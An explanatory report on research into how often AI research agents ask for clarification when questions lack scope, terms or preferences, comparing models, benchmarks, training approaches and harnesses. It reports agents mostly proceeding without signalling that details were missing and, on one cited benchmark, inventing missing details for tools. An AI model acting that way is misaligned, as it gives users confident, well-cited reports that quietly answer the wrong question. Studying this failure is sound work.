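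Research agents, which search the web and write long reports, rarely asked even when important details were missing. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* compares answers to complete questions with answers to versions that lacked the scope, the technical terms and the user's preferences. On the vaguest versions, GPT-5.4 asked for clarification in 13% to 18% of cases, depending on the question set. In 55% to 74% of cases, its response gave no sign that anything was missing. Two smaller models built for research, DR Tulu and Tongyi DeepResearch, asked in at most 2% of cases.

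The reports then covered between a quarter and two-thirds less of what the original questions called for, but their citations were about as accurate as before. In one example, the complete question was about a drug for bleeding after tonsil surgery. Without the mention of surgery, DR Tulu wrote mostly about bleeding in the lungs, and its score fell from 0.83 to 0.42. Accurate citations could make this kind of mistake harder to spot, because nothing in the report looks wrong.

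Reports still lost quality when agents stated an assumption, and in three of the four conditions they lost more than when agents noticed nothing missing. The statements may not have caused the extra loss, since agents may have stated assumptions mainly when the gap was large. But a reader who sees the assumption may still have to commission a second report.

Other benchmarks show similar behaviour. *AgentAbstain* (2026) cites one on which ten models asked too rarely, a problem that worsened as conversations grew longer, and another on which agents tended to invent missing details for their tools. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026) cites CAR-bench, on which leading models resolved fewer than half of the ambiguous requests consistently because they acted too early.

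### Why these results can't settle which training method works

GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 asked far more often than Grok 4.6. The comparison does not show which part of their training made the difference, because each company combines demonstrations, human preferences, automatic checks and written rules in its own way. Newsroom America reports that OpenAI trains its models to respect the boundaries in its Spec. Darwin AI says that Anthropic trains Claude to recognise uncertainty and ask, which could involve any of these methods. None of these comparisons tests one model at each stage of training, as AbstentionBench did with Tülu 3.

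*CLEAT* (2026) trained an agent to ask when a question is valuable, and the agent asked on 85.6% of underspecified instructions. If a commercial assistant rarely asks, its developer may therefore have decided that most users would rather get an answer straight away.

The test setup also matters. In their experiments on incomplete tasks, Pu and colleagues gave agents a tool for asking questions and told them in the prompt to use it when details were missing. The research agents had no hint that a question might be incomplete. Either choice is defensible, but the resulting rates are not comparable.

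The harness an agent runs in can affect how often it asks for clarification more than the model does. Huang and colleagues found that agents asked in 26.6% of incomplete tasks in the NullClaw harness and in 8.5% to 10.7% in the other three, a wider spread than they found between models. Among the models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Luna had the highest success rates with complete instructions and the lowest with incomplete ones. The harness also affected success. Moving from OpenClaw to NullClaw raised DeepSeek V4 Pro's average success on incomplete tasks by 8.6 points and lowered GPT-5.6 Sol's by 8.1. Someone who tested these two models in only one harness could easily mistake a difference caused by the harness for an effect of training.
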